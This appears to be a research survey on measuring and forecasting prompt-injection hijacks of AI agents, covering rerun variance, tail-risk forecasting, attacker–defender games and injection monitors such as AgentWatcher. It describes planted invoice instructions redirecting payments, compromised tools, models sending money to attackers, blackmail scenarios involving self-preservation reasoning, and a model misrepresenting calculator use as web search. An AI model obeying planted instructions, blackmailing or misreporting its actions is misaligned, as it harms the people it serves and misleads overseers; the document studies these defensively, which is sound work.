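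With few reruns, chance also makes situations look more different than they are. If every propensity were 0.5 and a tester ran each situation four times, the observed shares would scatter between 0 and 1, and *V* calculated directly from them would be about 0.25 instead of 0. Jia and colleagues subtract the scatter expected from chance.

### Results with and without reasoning

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B behaved almost like the first case. Its read-time share over the four groups of tasks was 0.91, and only 7% of situations were mixed. The average propensity was 0.97 in banking situations where the original run had ended in a hijack, and 0.06 in the other banking situations. With reasoning on, the read-time share fell to 0.62 and the share of mixed situations rose to 28%.

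| Model and tasks | *V* without reasoning | *V* with reasoning | Hijacked runs without | Hijacked runs with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four groups | 0.91 | 0.62 | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 0.81 | 0.64 | 94% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 0.53 | 0.30 | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 0.52 | 0.39 | 62% | 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13% | 12% |

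The fall for Qwen3-8B is well established. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.38, and *V* fell in every group of tasks, most of all on travel, from 0.90 to 0.35. Reasoning runs normally use slightly different sampling settings, so the researchers also changed those settings alone, and *V* stayed the same. Their prediction, written down before the experiments, required *V* to fall in at least two model families, and Nemotron was the second. The evidence for Gemini is weaker, because the interval for its combined result includes zero.

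SmolLM3 is an exception. Even without reasoning, most of its variance lay among reruns of the same situation, so reasoning could not make the outcome much less predictable. In one run it wrote that the injected request had nothing to do with its task, but sent money to the attacker's account in the next call. A low *V* can therefore reflect erratic behaviour as well as deliberation.

Reasoning made the Qwen3 models harder to hijack but Nemotron and Gemini easier to hijack. It also changed which situations were dangerous. For Qwen3-8B, the propensities to be hijacked with and without reasoning had a correlation of only 0.61, compared with 0.98 when only the sampling settings changed. Tests that a company runs with reasoning off are therefore an unreliable guide to how its assistant will behave with reasoning on.

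Reasoning also had no consistent effect in Anthropic's coding tests. In its graphical-interface tests, however, reasoning cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 3.57% to 0.18% on Claude Opus 5 and from 4.86% to 2.25% on Claude Sonnet 5.

Why reasoning lowers *V* is unknown. Jia and colleagues suggest that the model is weighing two conflicting requests that both look legitimate. On banking tasks, *V* fell by 0.25 when the injection was disguised as a message from the user, but by only 0.06 when it was openly presented as an override of earlier instructions. The model reasoned for about as long in both cases, so length alone can't explain the difference. These results fit their explanation, but three attack templates on one set of tasks are weak evidence for it, and the researchers did not test the cause directly.

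All these results come from AgentDojo, and apart from Gemini the models in the table are small. Every model in the table started from episodes that Qwen3-8B had begun without reasoning, so most were continuing a history that another agent had written. The method also has little to measure when hijacks are very rare. For example, DeepSeek-v4-flash complied in one of 120 runs, which is too few to estimate how its propensity to comply varies. Many current models resist familiar attacks about as well, so useful replays would require attacks developed against those models.

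### How the outcome takes shape during reasoning

To find out when the outcome is settled, Jia and colleagues took each run in a mixed situation, cut the reasoning off after 30%, 50% or 70% of its length, and sampled four continuations from that point. In the running example, this would mean stopping the assistant halfway through its thoughts about the invoice and letting it finish four times. If all four continuations change the merchant's account, the first half of the reasoning has probably settled the outcome, whereas if only two do, the outcome is still open.

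The determined share, *D*, is the fraction of the variance left over at read time that the text so far has settled. It is 0 before the reasoning begins and would be 1 if the text so far fixed the outcome completely. For Qwen3-8B on banking tasks, it was 0.36 after 30% of the reasoning, 0.55 after 50% and 0.62 after 70%. The total share of variance settled by a given point is *V* + (1 − *V*)*D*. On banking tasks with reasoning, this total rose from 0.66 at read time (the value of *V*) to 0.78, 0.84 and 0.87 at those three points.

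*D* rose less evenly elsewhere. For Qwen3-14B, it only went from 0.30 to 0.32 between 30% and 50% of the reasoning, and then jumped to 0.66. These estimates are based on 32 to 39 mixed situations per setting and four continuations per cut, so the overall rise is more certain than the shape of any one curve. The researchers also cut the reasoning only at the step where the agent first read the injection. On Slack tasks, hijacks often came a few steps later, so more of the outcome may have been settled in those later steps.

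An agent can notice an injection without following it. In the mixed banking situations, most runs that ended in a hijack discussed the injection early in their reasoning, but so did nearly half of those that resisted. A monitor could still intervene between the agent noticing the injection and following it, though how well monitors use that interval is a separate question.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used similar resampling earlier to study why models act as they do. Macar and colleagues argued that a single chain of thought is a poor basis for explaining a model's behaviour, because the model could have written many others. They measured the influence of a piece of reasoning by regenerating only the text after it. In scenarios where a model resorts to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did so. The reasoning as a whole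 can therefore shape an outcome even when the sentence that looks most like a motive does not, and *D* can't show which sentences matter. Macar and colleagues also found that inserting artificial text had small and unstable effects compared with resampling the model's own. Jia and colleagues used prefixes the agent had written itself, and found that forcing it to continue from them did not significantly change its overall compliance.

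*Therefore I am. I Think* seems to suggest the opposite. In it, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report that a simple probe could decode a model's decision about calling a tool from its activations with very high confidence before the model began to answer, in some cases before it produced a single token of reasoning. When they altered the activations along the direction the probe had found, behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When behaviour changed, the model's reasoning often justified the new choice. This suggests that some reasoning rationalises a choice the model has already made.

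The two findings can be reconciled because a probe of this kind compares different requests. Two reruns of the same situation have essentially the same activations before the first new token, so the probe must give them the same score even if only one ends in a hijack. The probe can still score well overall. For example, if situations had hijack propensities of 0.9 or 0.1, a monitor that used only the situation would reach an AUC of 0.90, even though the situation leaves 36% of the variance in outcomes unexplained. Esakkiraja and colleagues show that the model's early state strongly influences the choice, and a *V* of 0.62 implies the same. The decisions they studied also involved no adversary, and whether a task calls for a tool is often obvious from the request.

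*Why2Speak* (2026), also outside security, reports a result closer to the one for Qwen3. Its models must decide whether to intervene in a situation. Without reasoning, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly before the model had written anything (AUC 0.997). With reasoning, the decision was hard to read until near the end, when the AUC rose sharply to 0.976. This late jump is more like the result for Qwen3-14B than the steadier rise in Qwen3-8B, so when a decision forms may vary with the model and the task as much as *V* does.

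### Why one run is a poor label

Most agent-security benchmarks run each task once and record the agent as hijacked or not. That label is nearly always right when the agent's propensity to be hijacked is 0.97, but when it is 0.7, about three testers in ten will record that the agent resisted.

Variation between runs is a practical problem for agents that reason. Jia and colleagues found that two runs of the same task agreed in 90% to 99% of cases when the Qwen3, Nemotron and Llama models did not reason, but in 65% to 94% of cases when the Qwen3 and Nemotron models did.

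Testers can rerun each task and take the majority result, but the number of runs they need depends on the propensity. If the propensity is 0.7, a majority of three runs matches the more likely outcome 78% of the time, and reaching 90% takes nine runs. If the propensity is 0.6, reaching 90% takes about 40. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, Jia and colleagues calculated that 90% reliability took three runs per task on banking, seven on Slack and 11 on travel. On office tasks, where hijacks were rare, one run was enough. Nemotron needed 17.

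A majority label also discards the most useful information, because a propensity of 0.4 and one of 0 both become "resisted". If the aim is to rank situations by how dangerous they are, the average over *n* runs is a better measure. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which compares the performance of different agent configurations, uses a standard formula for the reliability of such averages. In terms of *V*, it is

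*nV* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*V*]

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured averages that reflects real differences between situations. With three runs per situation, a *V* of 0.62 gives a reliability of 0.83. For Qwen3-8B on travel tasks, *V* is 0.35, and reliability exceeds 0.8 only with eight or more runs per situation.

The overall attack success rate is much steadier than the individual labels because errors in both directions partly cancel. Across whole groups of tasks, its standard deviation between repetitions was 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. One run per task is often enough to show that a model is badly vulnerable, but it is weak evidence for small differences. On travel tasks, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 4.6 points, but 14% of simulated comparisons with one run per task and setting showed an increase. Developers also use single-run labels to train and score monitors,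 so a monitor that correctly rates a situation as dangerous is marked wrong if the attack happened to fail in the recorded run.

Setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it samples, to zero does not guarantee identical replies. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. The replies matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, but in only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even if the replies were always identical, a test at temperature zero would measure a different system from an agent deployed at a higher temperature.

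Their main experiments show that the grader also adds noise. They studied jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from chat models, and used language models to judge the answers. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when ten verdicts on an answer had to agree, but this drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature zero, so the instability was in the judging. AgentDojo avoids this problem by having a program check what the agent did, but the public red-teaming competition relied partly on a language model to grade concealment.

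### Repeated runs in other studies

The competition provides a rough check on larger models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models that had originally fallen for them, many failed. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. If *r* is the probability that a successful attack succeeds on a rerun, the definition of *V* implies that

*V* = (*r* − *ȳ*) / (1 − *ȳ*)

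These models complied so rarely that *ȳ* is close to zero, so *V* is roughly equal to *r*, or at least about 0.5. That is closer to the value for Gemini 2.5 Flash than to the value for Qwen3-8B without reasoning, although most of the competition's models weren't reasoning either. The estimate is crude, because the organisers limited how many attacks they took from each scenario and because noise in the concealment grade lowers *r*. It still suggests that run-to-run variation under attack is not limited to small models.

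Two other 2026 studies repeated whole tests. One of them, *SkillSafetyBench*, attacks agents through skills, the packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for particular jobs. It ran 60 cases three times and found a fairly stable overall attack success rate. The number of successful attacks was identical in all three runs for 16 of the 30 categories and changed for the other 14. Even where the number was identical, different attacks could have succeeded in different runs, since each category had about two cases. Jia and colleagues also found a steady total with less steady results within it.

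*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports more variation. It tested six combinations of model and scenario type three times each, and the standard deviation of the attack success rate averaged 7.1 points. For GPT-5.4, the most resistant of the three models, it was 5.8 points in one scenario type and zero in the other. The numbers are consistent with sets of only ten and six tasks, so one task ending differently could move the rate by 10 points or more. The attacker was also a language model that improvised its side of the conversation, so repeated runs mix the attacker's variation with the agent's.

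Long interactions leave more room for an outcome to change. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations averaging 14.7 turns and found that some failures appeared only after several safe steps. Many of the attackers were hostile users who adapted to each reply, so the agent kept facing new pressure. A late failure in such a conversation doesn't show that the agent was undecided earlier.

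An agent's behaviour also varies between runs when nobody is attacking it. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gave current models, including GPT-6 Astra, 110 harmless requests that could have risky consequences, with five attempts at each. The Gemini and DeepSeek models reversed order when a task counted as safe only if all five attempts were safe, instead of at least one. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) analysed 2,128 runs of nine models on simulated business tasks and measured damage by comparing the database before and after each run. In the main test, no combination of model and task caused damage on every run.

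That result differs from the replay experiment, where many injections hijacked Qwen3-8B every time. Khurdi's equivalent of *V*, calculated over 100 combinations of model and task, was only 0.21. The comparison is loose, but a planted instruction pushes every rerun in the same direction, which doesn't happen with ordinary mistakes. Hijacks may therefore be more repeatable than such mistakes, at least for agents that don't reason.

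Khurdi's data also show that a single clean run can easily mislead. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, made an unauthorised and irreversible change in five of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, a single test would miss the problem 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

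## How far can failures in deployment be forecast from tests?

A company can rerun its assistant on a few hundred test invoices, but the assistant may later read hundreds of thousands of real ones. A forecast has to extrapolate from the tests both to more attempts on the same kind of input and to inputs that nobody has tested. The mathematics for both is fairly well developed, but whether it applies depends mostly on whether somebody is choosing the inputs to make the assistant fail.

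### Repeated attempts

The simplest forecast assumes that attempts are independent, so the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the success rate for one attempt. The table compares these forecasts with the rates Anthropic published for Gray Swan's fixed benchmark.

| Model | One attempt | Ten, predicted | Ten, published | 15, predicted | 15, published |
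|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The predictions are too high in every row. Rounding can explain this for Fable 5.1 but not for Opus 5. Fable 5.1's more exact one-attempt rate is 0.07%, from which the formula gives 0.7% and 1.0%, matching the published figures. Opus 5's true one-attempt rate could be anywhere from 0.35% to 0.45%, but even 0.35% gives 5.1% after 15 attempts, which is still too high.

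The rest of the gap probably comes from unequal difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed 3.2% of the time in one scenario in eight and never in the others. The average is still 0.4%, but the success rate is 3.5% after ten attempts and 4.8% after 15, very close to the published figures. Attempts on the other scenarios never succeed, and a second success in a vulnerable scenario doesn't count. Unequal difficulty can only lower the result, so applying the formula to an average rate gives an upper limit, provided attempts within each scenario are independent.

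This matters much more when the attacker has many attempts. With equal difficulty, 200 attempts at 0.4% each would break 55% of scenarios. If only one scenario in eight is vulnerable, they would break 12.5%. When the older version of Shade attacked Claude Sonnet 5, its success rate of 0.3% per attempt would have meant about 18 broken scenarios out of 40 with equal difficulty, but the actual number was seven. (Shade refines its attacks as it goes, so its attempts are not strictly independent either.)

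### Extrapolating with a Beta distribution

Attackers can automate thousands of attempts, but testers can seldom run that many for every case. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the result of many attempts from a much smaller number. The paper studies jailbreaks, so each case is a harmful question and a success is a harmful answer, but the same mathematics could apply to planted instructions.

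They assume that each case has its own fixed success probability *θ*, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, *α* and *β*. A case survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − *θ*)^*N*. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of cases that survive, which for large *N* is approximately

[Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] × *N*^(−*α*)

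Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers between the integers. The surviving share falls as a power of *N*, far more slowly than it would if all cases were equally difficult. A small *α* means that many cases are nearly immune, so the success rate rises slowly. (One sentence in the paper reverses this relation, but its formulas imply it.)

If testers have already measured the success rate *A*(*n*) after *n* attempts, the part with the gamma functions cancels out:

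1 − *A*(*N*) = [1 − *A*(*n*)] × (*n* / *N*)^*α*

If 100 attempts leave 40% of cases unbroken and the fitted *α* is 0.3, then 1,000 attempts will leave about 20% unbroken, and 10,000 will leave about 10%.

Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful questions, predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts and compared it with the actual rate. The mean error across twelve combinations of attacker, target model and grader was 1.66 percentage points. They also applied the independence formula to each question separately, using its observed success rate. This gave a mean error of 12.04 points and tended to underestimate the success rate, because the method assumes that if all 100 attempts at a question failed, every later attempt will fail too.

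The method can also run in reverse to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In three examples, its estimates of the number needed to break 95% of questions were within 20% of the true number. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters and capitals worked less often on the first attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

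These are good results for a tenfold extrapolation, but the targets were easy to break. The lowest true success rate after 1,000 attempts was 72%, and in half of the combinations it was above 97%, which left little room for a forecast to be too high. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on a model like Fable 5.1, where 15 attempts from a fixed set succeed 1.0% of the time. Feng and colleagues also say that *α* and *β* describe one attacker, target, grader and set of questions, and could change if any of those changed.

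Grader errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly calls one harmless answer in 1,000 harmful, over 1,000 attempts it will report at least one harmful answer on 63% of the questions that the model handled perfectly. Monteuuis and colleagues found much larger inconsistencies than that in some graders, so a forecast for thousands of attempts needs a very reliable check of each outcome.

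### The riskiest of many inputs

Real use also brings inputs that were not in the test set, and a few may be far more dangerous than anything in it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how dangerous the worst of them will be. It starts from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response will show the unwanted behaviour. An agent's propensity to obey a planted instruction is the same kind of quantity. The elicitation probability is informative even when no test query has produced a failure, because a query with a 1% chance of causing one is more worrying than a query with a 0.001% chance.

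They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

A higher score means a riskier query. The score uses a double logarithm because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If *p* grew tenfold with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, it would go from 1% to 10% to 100% and could then rise no further. The score has no upper limit, so it can keep rising by equal steps while *p* approaches 1.

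The equal steps come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel shape, for which the probability of exceeding a score *x* is

*S*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*s*))

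where *μ* sets the location and *s* the spread. When *x* is large, the term e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*s*) is very small. Since 1 − e^(−*ε*) is almost equal to *ε* for small *ε*, this gives

log *S*(*x*) ≈ −(*x* − *μ*)/*s*

This is a straight line. If the maxima follow a Gumbel distribution, the upper tail of the individual scores is also approximately straight. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds, which is *μ* + *s* log *n*. Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore raises this score by the same amount.

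Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least 1%. These two points determine the line, which gives the last two rows of the table.

| Share of queries above this level | −log *p* | Score *ψ* | Elicitation probability *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
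| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.41 to the score, which cuts −log *p* by a third. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and found none riskier than 1% would expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries to reach about 13%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest test scores.

A deployment can also fail when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, at least one failure is almost certain. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this aggregate risk by combining measured and extrapolated probabilities.

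### How accurate the tail forecasts are

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

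The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Most of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, because the researchers were measuring the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. The average error there was only a factor of about 1.5, or 17 percentage points.

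All the models in these tests date from 2024, and the simulated adversaries did not adapt to them. Later studies have examined the method's weaknesses, but mostly on small open models and without planted instructions.

One weak point is that measuring small probabilities takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They adjust a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer to correct for the adjustment. An answer that the adjustment makes 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than rerunning the original model, but it requires access to the model's weights.

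Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can change the risk by orders of magnitude. Phi-4, a small open model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering one test question harmfully, but a 19% chance for the riskiest of 25 paraphrases. The propensity measured on one test invoice may therefore be a poor guide to the propensity on a reworded version.

The risk was easier to predict across a whole collection of paraphrases. Estimates from 30% of the collection accurately predicted the worst case in the other 70%. But the researchers divided the paraphrases at random, so nearly every question in the 70% also had paraphrases in the 30%. Forecasting the response to new kinds of question would be harder.

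*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a forecast can be too low even when the test inputs are a fair sample of real ones, because the sample may lack a rare kind of input. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 contains a planted instruction. A random test set of 1,000 invoices has a 90% chance of containing none of these. If it contains none, its highest scores all come from harmless invoices, and a line through those scores gives no information about invoices with planted instructions. Among 100,000 real invoices, there would be about ten.

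Forecasts can also be too low on natural data. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and forecast the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. They also proved that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extreme cases, so a forecast of extreme cases can be wrong even when the test inputs resemble real ones on the whole.

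Their remedy is to train the model itself so that its highest scores lie closer to the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60, and made the worst cases less risky. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had eight billion parameters, and they tested it on the same kinds of task they used in training.

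### Forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' behaviour with what the models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. They then counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new replies. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates in real use, and reconstructed what the method would have predicted for earlier releases.

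OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared the rates of misbehaviour predicted by simulation with the real rates. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Overall, however, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, because many rates barely changed.

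The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a web search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the simulation had been perfect, and only the users' conversations had changed between releases, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

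That is encouraging evidence that ordinary use is stable enough to forecast from, but it doesn't cover cases like the fraudster's invoice. The researchers left out conversations with file attachments and all traffic from business customers, outside developers and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages and does not replace adversarial testing. Most importantly, ChatGPT's users were not studying the forecast and changing their messages to make it fail.

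### An attacker who has seen the defence

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for adversaries, who may adjust their queries to the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to measure failures as rare as one in a billion outputs, and also notes in its introduction that adversarial inputs can make such failures far more common. A larger sample of data from before the defence existed would not solve this problem, because attackers who have seen the defence can choose their inputs in response to it, which changes the distribution of inputs.

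A small game with invented numbers shows the effect. A fraudster can spend £50 to plant an instruction in an invoice, or £300 to compromise one of the assistant's tools so that it returns a planted instruction. A successful hijack moves £8,200 from the company to the fraudster. The company can inspect either invoices or tool results, but not both. Each cell of the table gives the fraudster's chance of success and expected profit.

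| Company's choice | Attack through an invoice | Attack through a tool |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 20%, £1,590 | 10%, £520 |
| Inspect invoices | 2%, £114 | 10%, £520 |
| Inspect tool results | 20%, £1,590 | 1%, −£218 |

Before the company inspects invoices, the fraudster attacks through them, so all the attacks that the company records arrive that way. The company starts inspecting invoices, replays the recorded attacks and finds that 2% now succeed, so it forecasts a loss of £164 per attack. But attacking through a tool is now more profitable, so the fraudster switches to that. These attacks have a 10% chance of success, and the company's expected loss is £820 per attack. The forecast was too low by a factor of five, even though the replay correctly measured the success rate of the old attack.

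Security researchers call this a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker responds. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) argues that this is the natural model for many real systems, because attackers often have time to study defences that are visible and stay the same after deployment. *CoER* (2026), which models planted instructions as a game between attacker and agent, says that for a fixed number of attempts, feedback can widen the attacker's options but never narrow them. An attacker who learns how the agent responded can always ignore that information.

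The company can still make a useful forecast if it assumes the fraudster will make the best possible response. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the defender chooses the option that minimises the attacker's best chance of success. Here, the company would inspect invoices and expect a 10% success rate for attacks. If it can keep its daily choice secret, it can do better by inspecting invoices on a random 80% of days and tool results on the rest. An attack through an invoice then succeeds 5.6% of the time and brings an expected profit of £409, against £372 for an attack through a tool. A fraudster who knows the 80% figure but not the day's choice will therefore go back to invoices, and the company's expected loss falls to £459.

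All this depends on the table having the right columns. If nobody at the company has thought of compromised tools, its table has only the invoice column, and more data on invoices won't add the missing one. The red-teaming results show how large the resulting error can be. Against unchanged models, new attacks multiplied the success rate about sevenfold in CAISI's evaluation and more than thirtyfold in Gray Swan's coding tests of Claude Opus 5. A Beta distribution fitted to the earlier results could have predicted what the earlier attackers would achieve with more attempts, but it would have contained no information about the later attackers.

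### Costs, uncertainty and detection

The game assumes an attacker who sees the whole table and calculates correctly. Real attackers have limited knowledge of the target and risk being detected, which Anthropic cites in calling its adaptive tests permissive, and both factors affect the forecast.

The cost of switching can keep an attacker using a familiar method. If compromising a tool cost more than £706, the fraudster would earn more from the weakened invoice attack, and the company's replay forecast of 2% would be right. Uncertainty has a similar effect. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models attackers on a scale from random choice to an exact best response. A fraudster who chose at random between invoices and tools while the company was inspecting invoices would succeed 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the replay and 10% under the best response.

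Detection limits how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting the company, which then blocks the attacker permanently. An attacker who can keep trying until blocked has only about a 7% chance of ever succeeding. If only 1% of failures alert the company, the chance is about 29%. Without detection, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. The forecast therefore depends as much on how often the company notices failed attacks as on how well the model resists them.

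This reply is reasonable for an attacker who targets one company, but weaker when many companies use the same model. Anthropic itself points out that an attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. At a success rate of 0.4%, a thousand companies that each receive one such e-mail can expect four hijacks between them, and no company sees a second attempt. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of an agent, where the victim's monitors record nothing. They can learn much about the model this way, though little about a particular company's tools and rules.

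The effort an attack takes will also change, because once somebody has discovered a new method, others can copy it easily. A forecast that relies on an attack being difficult needs revision when the attack becomes public, even if the company's assistant and its defences have stayed the same.

### What a company can still forecast

If the attacker's method and number of attempts are fixed, testers can predict the success rate, often to within a few percentage points, by running repeated tests and fitting a distribution to the results. This is useful for comparing two versions of an assistant or estimating the danger from an attack tool already in circulation. A company can also forecast ordinary errors from past use, as OpenAI did, as long as it updates the data and no one is trying to provoke the errors.

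In red-teaming, a high attack success rate is more trustworthy than a low one. If a tester hijacks an assistant in half of all attempts, an attack that good exists, and the company can expect someone to find it again unless the assistant changes. If every attempt fails, the result applies only to the attacks the tester tried. Neither result predicts what the next method of attack will be, when somebody will find it or how well it will work.

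A company can also limit the damage without knowing the method of attack. If the bank stops the assistant from sending more than £10,000 a day to newly changed accounts, and a clerk checks those payments against suppliers' own records every five days, a fraudster can take at most £50,000 through such accounts before the check. That maximum is the same for a planted instruction, a compromised tool or an attack that nobody has invented yet. It holds only if the assistant cannot alter the daily limit or the records, and the clerk notices the fraud.

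## Can a hijack be detected from what the agent reads and computes?

The earliest chances to catch the fraudster's invoice come before the payments assistant takes any action, such as editing the supplier record. A text classifier can examine the invoice as it arrives, and a probe can examine the assistant's activations once it has processed the invoice. But these early monitors have to predict what the assistant might do from evidence about what it has read.

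### Monitors that read incoming text

The simplest filters take a document and return a score. Invoices are hard to score because legitimate ones are full of instructions, such as to pay within 30 days or quote a reference number. Whether an instruction is hostile depends on what the user asked for, which a filter that sees only the document can't take into account.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs when the agent proposes an action. A small model first processes the user's task, everything the agent has read and the proposed action. The software then finds the three short stretches of text that most influenced the action, judging by the small model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It keeps up to 210 tokens around each stretch, so the monitor receives at most 630 tokens from a context that may contain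 many thousands.

A second model, with four billion parameters, receives these passages, a one-sentence summary of the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. It writes some brief reasoning and answers yes or no. If it answers yes, it also copies out the planted instruction.

Ten general rules describe what counts as an injection, such as text that takes control away from the user's task, overrides the developer's instructions, requests secrets or extra work, is meant to direct tools or money, or is disguised as a system message. Four more rules give exceptions for agents that use tools. For example, an instruction is not an injection if the user's task requires it or if it comes from a source the user named.

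These rules conflict in the running example. The extra line tries to redirect a payment, which the general rules forbid. But the clerk named the invoice, so a monitor that applied the exception for named sources literally would allow the line. Deleting the exception would make the monitor flag ordinary requests in any e-mail that a user had asked the agent to act on.

Wang and colleagues compared AgentWatcher with other detectors on AgentDojo and on WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with one attempt per case, and the share of harmless tasks the agent handled correctly.

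| Detector | AgentDojo, attacks | AgentDojo, harmless tasks | WASP, attacks | WASP, harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 73% | 31% | 99% |
| PromptGuard | 13% | 40% | 26% | 99% |
| PIGuard | 6% | 71% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7% | 73% | 4% | 99% |
| AgentWatcher | 1% | 71% | 2% | 99% |

PIGuard did little damage to harmless tasks on AgentDojo but ruined nearly all of those on WASP. PromptGuard had the opposite pattern. So a company can't assume that a detector with few false alarms on emails will have few on web pages or invoices.

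For AgentWatcher, Wang and colleagues report how many harmless tasks the agent lost instead of a false positive rate. The completion rate fell from 73% to 71%, so the agent lost about 3% of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have completed, though with 200 sampled cases the difference could be chance. The false positive rate per check could be lower than 3%, since one task may involve several checks, or higher, since a false alarm on a task the agent would have failed anyway doesn't count as a lost task.

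Some false alarms are hard to avoid. In one case, a user had asked an agent to buy a set of pencils, and the agent's context included an e-mail from someone called Alice, who wanted a light bulb and gave her account password so the recipient could pay for it. The e-mail was harmless but matched several of the rules. Wang and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably classify such a message without knowing whether its source is trustworthy.

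Each check took 8.2 seconds on one data-centre processor, so Wang and colleagues suggest running the monitor only before risky actions. That would suit a payments assistant that rarely needs to change a supplier's account. Selecting passages helped mainly with long material. On AgentDojo, the monitor did just as well when given the whole context, but in a code-completion test, selecting passages cut the success rate of one attack from 10% to 3%.

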